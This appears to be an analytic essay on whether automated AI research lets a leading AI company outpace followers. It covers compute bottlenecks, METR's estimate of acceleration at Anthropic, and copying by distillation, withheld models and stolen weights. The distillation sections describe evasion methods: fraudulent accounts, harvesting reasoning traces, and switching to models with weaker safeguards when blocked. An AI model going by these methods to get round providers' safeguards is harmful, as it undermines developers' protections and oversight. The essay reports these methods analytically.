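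With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated work, the gap peaks after roughly two years at only 4.6 doublings, a factor of about 24, and takes longer to close.

A ceiling therefore guarantees that the follower catches up in software, provided it has as many chips as the leader and can keep working. But in the more extreme version of the example, the leader is more than a thousand times ahead for about five and a half months. A lower ceiling limits how far ahead the leader can get.

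### Experiments need chips

Automated researchers may produce ideas much faster than a company can test them. If progress depends on experiments that need chips, adding more automated researchers without adding chips may achieve little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, which is how easily extra thinking can replace extra compute in AI research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity above 1 would mean that thinking can largely stand in for compute, making an intelligence explosion possible. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits research progress, however many AI researchers there are.

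Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted research compute directly, because companies had bought far more compute per employee as its price fell. It was about zero when they instead counted experiments close in size to a frontier model, because frontier models had grown so quickly that the cost of each experiment had risen faster than salaries, despite cheaper chips.

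Neither result is strong evidence. The study had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the authors assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The second analysis therefore treats the number of frontier-sized experiments as constant, and the authors warn that it could be badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop can train a model as good as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that kind. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. But if they need to test ideas close to the frontier, better software won't let them run more tests on the same chips, because the frontier advances as the software improves.

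Researchers can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If this ability stayed fixed, it would give only a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, AI would have to keep getting better at making these predictions or at choosing which experiments to run. Eth and Davidson also expect more work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

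Some algorithmic improvements may work only in larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that past improvements helped large runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case it models, better algorithms eventually stop helping until the company gets more training compute. The gap between two companies would then depend mostly on their chips.

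### Training takes time

The leader benefits from many of its discoveries only after training a new model, and the largest training runs take months. But Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use part of each improvement to shorten the next run. For instance, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold improvement to train a better model.

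Davidson and Houlden added a requirement to their simulation that training time halve whenever software progress doubles in speed. This changed their results by only about two percentage points. But they put no lower limit on how short a training run could become, and training is only one part of developing a model.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers the whole cycle from an improvement to a better working successor. He compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. If the ratio of the first to the second, which he calls R, is above 1, gains amplify from one cycle to the next. The length of the cycle limits how fast they amplify, even with unlimited research effort. If R is 2 and a cycle takes three months, a small extra gain takes at least three months to double. So a leader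 needs to shorten testing and deployment as well as training, or its acceleration will reach a limit.

Burtsev's model also shows that the loop can run through several companies at once. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own research and gain another 0.3 from each other's discoveries. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have an R of 1.1 and both do. If the leader then cut its follower off, it would end its own acceleration too. This protects the follower only if it contributes enough to the leader's research, which a company that merely copies does not.

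### Research that AI does badly

Eth and Davidson begin their analysis at the point where AI can do all AI research. Before then, the work people still do may delay the rest.

Tadepalli treats efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks.

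He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases the estimate on METR's time horizons. By his calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that research can be automated this way. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI is good at improving a single measurable result, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and judge whether a model with better scores will be more useful. On this view, people may still have to do even short tasks that take judgement, so longer time horizons overstate how much research AI can take over. He expects progress in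 the coming years to be closer to linear than exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress from a narrow improvement could stall. Suppose that running a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the other, the total falls only by about half. The leader gets a growth spurt and then slows down. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly describes AI agents as robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. A follower could pick the same fruit once its own agents were good enough, so this kind of spurt would widen the gap only temporarily.

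The feedback loop from automated AI research can also be strong but narrow. AI might speed up algorithm research, coding and mathematics while improving more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. A follower could then fall far behind on the benchmarks where the leader does best, but still compete almost as well as before in other areas.

Lambert also objects that a company can't usefully direct thousands of agents at one problem. He describes a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents, less from 30 or 40, and can't think of 300 tasks to hand out each day. Similar models also tend to produce similar ideas. He invokes Amdahl's law from computing, which implies that if a tenth of a job can't be split up, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker could.

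Davidson and Houlden's simulations include a milder form of this objection, since doubling the number of AI researchers increases speed by only 23%. Lambert's version would rule out acceleration altogether, because he expects that adding agents will eventually stop helping. His example assumes that a person must plan the work. AI that could do the planning would remove that limit, although Lambert expects the models to run into the same problem.

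He also thinks that company politics over which projects get expensive chips slows progress, but only slightly. His argument is a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but it offers followers limited comfort because he also thinks that two or three companies are pulling away from the rest, with the best models and the money to build the next ones.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. To find out, they multiply three quantities:

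- **The return to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort. They use a value of 1, because both have grown about threefold a year.
- **The response of capability:** how much better models become as algorithms improve. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI.
- **The response of research:** how much more research gets done when models become more capable. This is the least certain of the three.

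With a return of 1, research effort has to double every time algorithmic efficiency doubles. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if each ECI point adds about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The recent figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. In February 2025 the benefit was unclear and may have been zero. Over that period the company's models gained 16 ECI points, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only work done with AI, not research as a whole.

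But 9% is an average, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. The latest models may already add more, and the next ones could cross the threshold. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, say in METR's July note that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Tadepalli is similarly undecided. When he varied his inputs across the published evidence, efficiency and capability both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

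A follower might not notice when the leader crosses the threshold. In Burtsev's model, gains amplify very slowly at first, so early acceleration looks like ordinary progress. More chips or staff can also speed up progress without bringing the loop closer to sustaining itself. To tell self-sustaining acceleration from other progress, a follower would have to know how much each new model adds to the leader's research and how much harder that research is becoming.

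## Is AI research already speeding up at the leading companies?

AI research is very probably already speeding up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that the company has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and that AI is now the main cause of the speedup.

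### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

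Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is a capability index, for which METR published several results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
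| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for solving hard benchmarks than easy ones. But the points have no natural unit, so ten points near the top may not be as big a step as ten points lower down. The comparison depends on how one assumes difficulty is distributed across tasks. When METR changed that assumption, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

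METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its grounds were that the evidence could help other developers speed up, so it evidently thinks it has methods worth copying. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

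### Tasks that a computer can check

A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is why models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics. It is harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. An index built mostly from gradable tasks can therefore rise faster than a model's usefulness in research.

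AI time horizons depend heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that public models in March 2026 had a time horizon of between a month and several years on easy-to-check software tasks. On METR's broader set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but they started from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs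 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The doubling time looks reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

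But a constant doubling time is steady exponential growth. Time horizons used to double every seven months, and the usual estimate had already fallen to about four months by the start of 2026. The further drop to 3.6 months is too small to be much evidence on whether automated research sped up progress this year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls the 80% subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a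 day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The most widely discussed public evidence is about code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code by May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

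Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out how much producing eight times as much code might raise a researcher's productivity. If the researcher used to spend half of each day coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Kwa gets an overall productivity gain between 2.75 and 2.91 whether extra code is a good or poor replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster, and the time saved will go into other research. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding perhaps 23 times as productive. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time on it, and a fivefold gain per hour is enough.

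The calculation depends more on how useful the code is. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, code output adjusted for the extra lines has grown 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. Some of the new code is barely useful, and some goes into products that do little for research. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

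Researchers also need chips for experiments, so research as a whole speeds up less than their own work does. Kwa cites a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace of research takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour.

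Staff report much larger gains, about fourfold in a March 2026 poll and about twelvefold on average in informal Slack polls in October. METR treats the Slack polls as very loose evidence. A good reason to discount them is that developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. People also use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped, as METR noted when it designed a survey to separate gains in speed from gains in value.

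Anthropic's tests suggest that AI helps most once a person has chosen the goal. In one test, each new model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

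There is less evidence about AI's research judgement. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This is a weak comparison with human researchers, because it covers only moments when the person had gone wrong and Claude did the judging. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, and that AI could speed it up a great deal even if it never learned to choose good problems.

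### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

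METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey cited in it was small and poorly framed.

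Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might meet the threshold very soon. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### Will the speed-up compound?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more:

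1. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
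3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, the gain in labour has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. She writes that if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The argument shows that even maintaining a doubled pace would require more and more help from AI. But the tenfold figure depends on METR's estimate of the pace, so it is not independent evidence for that estimate. The Slack polls provide independent but weak evidence for it.

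The polls may even be evidence against runaway growth. At the new pace of about 29 index points a year, Anthropic's models gained roughly 17 points between March and October, while the reported productivity gain rose from four to twelve. The productivity gain therefore grew about 7% per index point, less than half the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is needed for self-sustaining acceleration. This is only a rough check, because the two polls asked different questions in different ways, but it gives no sign that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

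The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic, so an error in that estimate would weaken both their forecasts and Cotra's. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made a slower forecast before METR's estimate appeared. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

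In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up may have a more ordinary cause, with Anthropic getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year or so earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

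Epoch AI data support the first half of this account. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. If nostalgebraist is right about the second half, Anthropic sped up once and has no particular reason to expect to do so again.

This is a strong objection to crediting AI with the change in late 2025, and METR largely accepts that other factors mattered then. It is a weaker objection to METR's view that AI caused most of the extra speed by October 2026. METR's reasons for that view are redacted, so outsiders can't determine whether it is right.

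Anthropic may instead have made a one-time jump with Mythos, its larger class of model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this explanation is defensible if you count only public models, but not if you include unreleased ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) combines the two explanations and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits METR's data quite well.

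All of these accounts include a period of faster progress. If the acceleration were sustaining itself, the pace would keep rising within that period. None of the public data shows such a rise, though a year of noisy scores may be too short to reveal one. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

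### The other companies

A follower is worse off only if the leader speeds up by more than it does. Suppose it is seven months behind a leader that has been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index. The leader then speeds up to 29 points a year, about the change METR measured at Anthropic. After one year, the result depends on how much the follower has sped up:

| Follower's pace | Capability gap after a year | Lag after a year | Time to reach the leader's present level |
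|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (no speed-up) | 23 points | 9.4 months | 18 months |
| 21 points a year (1.4 times) | 17 points | 6.9 months | 9.6 months |
| 29 points a year (same as the leader) | 9 points | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The gap starts at about 9 points. In the middle row it almost doubles, although the lag hardly changes.

Nobody appears to have published an assessment like METR's for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any Chinese developer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says AI wrote about half of Google's new code by 2026, but a share of code is even harder to convert into research speed than Anthropic's eightfold increase. Clark reports that chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a joint statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement gives no measurements, so it is of little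 use for comparing the companies' speeds.

Chinese researchers are working on parts of the same loop. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built AscendGYM, a benchmark for using AI to write kernels for Huawei's chips. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, and better ones would be especially useful to developers who cannot buy enough American chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark expects AscendGYM to help China develop its own form of self-improvement. But the benchmark's existence does not show how much faster Chinese research has become.

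Followers can use AI agents too, and any speedup they get narrows the leader's advantage. But if better models speed up research more, a follower with weaker models should get a smaller boost than the leader. A leader can also run far more copies of its own models than an outside customer could afford. No one has published a measurement of the leader's advantage.

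## Can a follower still copy what the leader discovers?

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, doubts that self-improvement protects a leader. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would have the best model and would have spent far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

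Whitfill's follower uses the leader's model as a researcher, and a researcher can help build a model better than itself. The leader's own loop depends on this too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view in September, when he said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). His claim is plausible for a model trained only to imitate a better one.

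Some followers already use a leader's model this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Alibaba had Claude help research new model designs and build its infrastructure for developing models. Zhipu had it write training tasks and grade other models' answers, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

A leader can try to stop a follower from building on its best model in several ways:

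- It can keep the model for its own research and sell a weaker one, a model that is very good at one narrow kind of work, or only the products that its AI makes.
- It can sell the model but limit how much each customer uses. If serious AI research takes hundreds of thousands of copies, a customer with a few hundred won't get far.
- It can forbid customers to build rival models with it. Whitfill asks how a company would enforce this, legally or technically. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China at all, and by its own account that has not kept Chinese developers out.

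A follower that stole the model's weights could get around all of these.

### How soon the follower needs access

The leader can start building GPT-9 as soon as it has GPT-8, while the follower has to wait for access to GPT-8. Overtaking the leader is harder than narrowing the gap, because the follower would have to make up more time building GPT-9 than it lost waiting, probably with fewer chips.

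Suppose the follower waits *a* months for access to the leader's model and then needs *b* months to build one as good. If the leader gains *p* points a month on a capability index, it will be p × (a + b) points ahead when the follower finishes. Copying has narrowed the gap only if this lead is smaller than the gap at the start.

The table assumes that the follower starts 8 points behind, about a seven-month lag at OpenAI's earlier pace, and that its training run takes three months.

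| Leader's pace | Longest total time for copying to narrow the gap | Longest wait for access |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 6.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 29 points a year | 3.3 months | 9 days |
| 58 points a year | 1.7 months | none, since training alone takes too long |

An increase from 15 to 29 points a year, about the change METR measured at Anthropic, cuts the time a follower can wait from over three months to nine days. A follower that could copy only part of the leader's discoveries would have even less time.

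If the leader's pace stops rising, repeated copying at least keeps the gap from growing further. If the pace keeps rising, the follower has to shorten its waiting and building time just as fast to prevent the gap from growing. The follower can also manage without the leader's model if it learns the method behind it, but then it has to reproduce the work, which usually takes longer.

### Papers and open models

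In their Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that a leader who moves faster often speeds up its competitors too. They call AI knowledge "leaky". OpenAI overtook Google using the language model design that Google had published in 2017. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But the release proved that reasoning models worked, and competitors shifted their efforts to them. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

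Both examples depend on the leader making something public. Google published a paper, and OpenAI launched a product. If OpenAI had used o1 only to speed up its own research, DeepSeek would have had no proof that the approach worked.

A leader with automated research has more reason to keep its methods secret, because each one can speed up all of its later work. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that it already thinks this way. Automated research may also produce thousands of small improvements instead of a few big ideas, and a rival can't work out that many from a product launch. Universities and other companies will still publish, and a follower's own AI can read and test what they publish. This keeps the follower close to the public state of the art, which may be some way behind the leader's.

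Open-weight models spread advances more effectively than papers do, because anyone can build on them directly. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 from Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. But most of the best American models are closed, so open weights now spread mainly Chinese advances. They help followers keep up with each other, and the leader can also adopt anything useful from them without publishing anything itself.

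### Distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. A follower can therefore get access to a model very soon after it goes on sale.

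Earlier that month, OpenAI had warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models and those of other leading American companies, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. TechInformed reports that Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested Anthropic might have gone public to build a case against Chinese companies getting more chips. Anthropic openly supports export controls, and its announcement presented distillation as a reason to keep them.

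In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Tom Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

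Anthropic published much larger figures in September, when it accused seven Chinese developers. It gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
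| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. The five counts add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

China's foreign ministry responded that it firmly opposed distortions of fact and attempts to smear China, according to *Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈*, from the Hong Kong channel Now財經台. ABC News reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to questions about similar accusations from American security agencies a few days earlier. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese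 firms. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to companies doing it covertly and without permission.

Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself. The counts measure how much the companies took but not how much they gained from it. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

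The most valuable data is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Xu Chao (许超, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that in one of Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The score was 71.8% when the model was trained only on summaries of the reasoning. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a follower's model weaker, but the summaries may still be valuable.

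On 12 October, Anthropic said that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. It said it had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt at distillation. Because distillers pay for what they use, the company says it gave up meaningful revenue by doing so. It urged other developers to do the same.

A follower can learn from any frontier model, so it needs only one that is poorly protected. Anthropic says that when Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, stronger safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to the best model of another American company, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

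Uren doubts that the American government can do much about this. Distillers get access through a grey market that also serves professors, programmers and hobbyists in China, and the resellers make money from all of them. In June, Washington reportedly planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Withheld and delayed models

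Followers have much more trouble copying a model that the leader doesn't sell. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

A follower may have to wait months to use a model of the same class as the leader's, as happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had a version from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model in early April but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software, because it was so good at hacking. Other customers got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards. The American government then put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June.

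At 29 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 8 points in the fifteen weeks between 24 February and 9 June. A follower that began 8 points behind could not have narrowed the gap by copying Fable 5, even on the day of its release.

Followers could learn from other models while Mythos Preview was withheld. Anthropic says Alibaba was collecting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were on general sale. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 in July, about five months behind the frontier. Moonshot evidently made progress without Mythos Preview, but nobody knows how much better K3 would have been if Moonshot had been able to use the stronger model from February.

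Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what hackers might do with it. Withholding models to hold back competitors would be a different decision, and it would mean giving up sales that pay for chips. Uren writes that the export controls probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they prevented almost everyone from using the models.

Automated research makes withholding models more attractive, because the leader can use the same chips either to serve customers or to run AI researchers. If those researchers speed up progress enough, the leader may earn more in the long run by selling less now. It can also sell its previous model while its staff use the new one. The follower could still copy the model on sale, but that model would always be older than the one the leader was using to pull ahead.

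### Staff and stolen weights

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, which Arbel and Tokson count among the main ways that AI advances spread. Automation could make hiring the leader's researchers less useful to a follower. If AI agents design the experiments and write the code, the people in charge may know what worked without knowing the details needed to reproduce it. A leader that needs fewer researchers can also share its secrets with fewer people.

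But the case of o1 suggests that just knowing which approach works can save a rival months. A researcher who leaves can still pass on that knowledge, even if the agents did all the detailed work. There is little evidence yet on which effect will be larger.

Theft is the method of copying least affected by a leader's decision to keep its models internal, because the weights still have to be stored on its computers. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI models in the networked data centres of private companies are easier targets than nuclear secrets in government facilities. They consider security at American AI companies often inadequate against skilled government hackers, and note that at least one major company has already had proprietary data stolen.

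A follower with stolen weights doesn't need a training run, and others can limit its use of the model only by limiting its chips. If the model can do AI research, the follower has also acquired the leader's automated researchers. Whitfill's argument is strongest in this case.

Stealing the leader's model helps a follower more when the leader is improving quickly, but the stolen model also becomes outdated sooner. Suppose capability doubles every month and the follower is seven months behind, so the leader's capability is 128 times the follower's. If the follower steals the leader's current model and needs two months to put it to use, the leader will then be ahead by a factor of 4. From then on, the follower has to keep pace through its own research or steal again, probably from a company that has tightened its security.

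### Is diffusion weakening?

The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng thinks that less is now leaking out of the American companies, while they are learning more from their own models. His essay, *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), appeared on the technology site TMTPost on 6 December 2026.

Qi writes that for two years, every improvement in Claude or GPT potentially gave Chinese developers a better model to learn from as well as stronger competition. The most valuable training data had become records of a strong model working through a long task, including its failed attempts and how it corrected them. The American companies are now trying to cut off that data, and they are using the same models to develop the next ones. Chinese developers therefore have to rely more on their own chips, data and ideas. American developers have also adopted Chinese ideas for making models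 cheaper to run, which erodes the main advantage that Chinese models had with customers.

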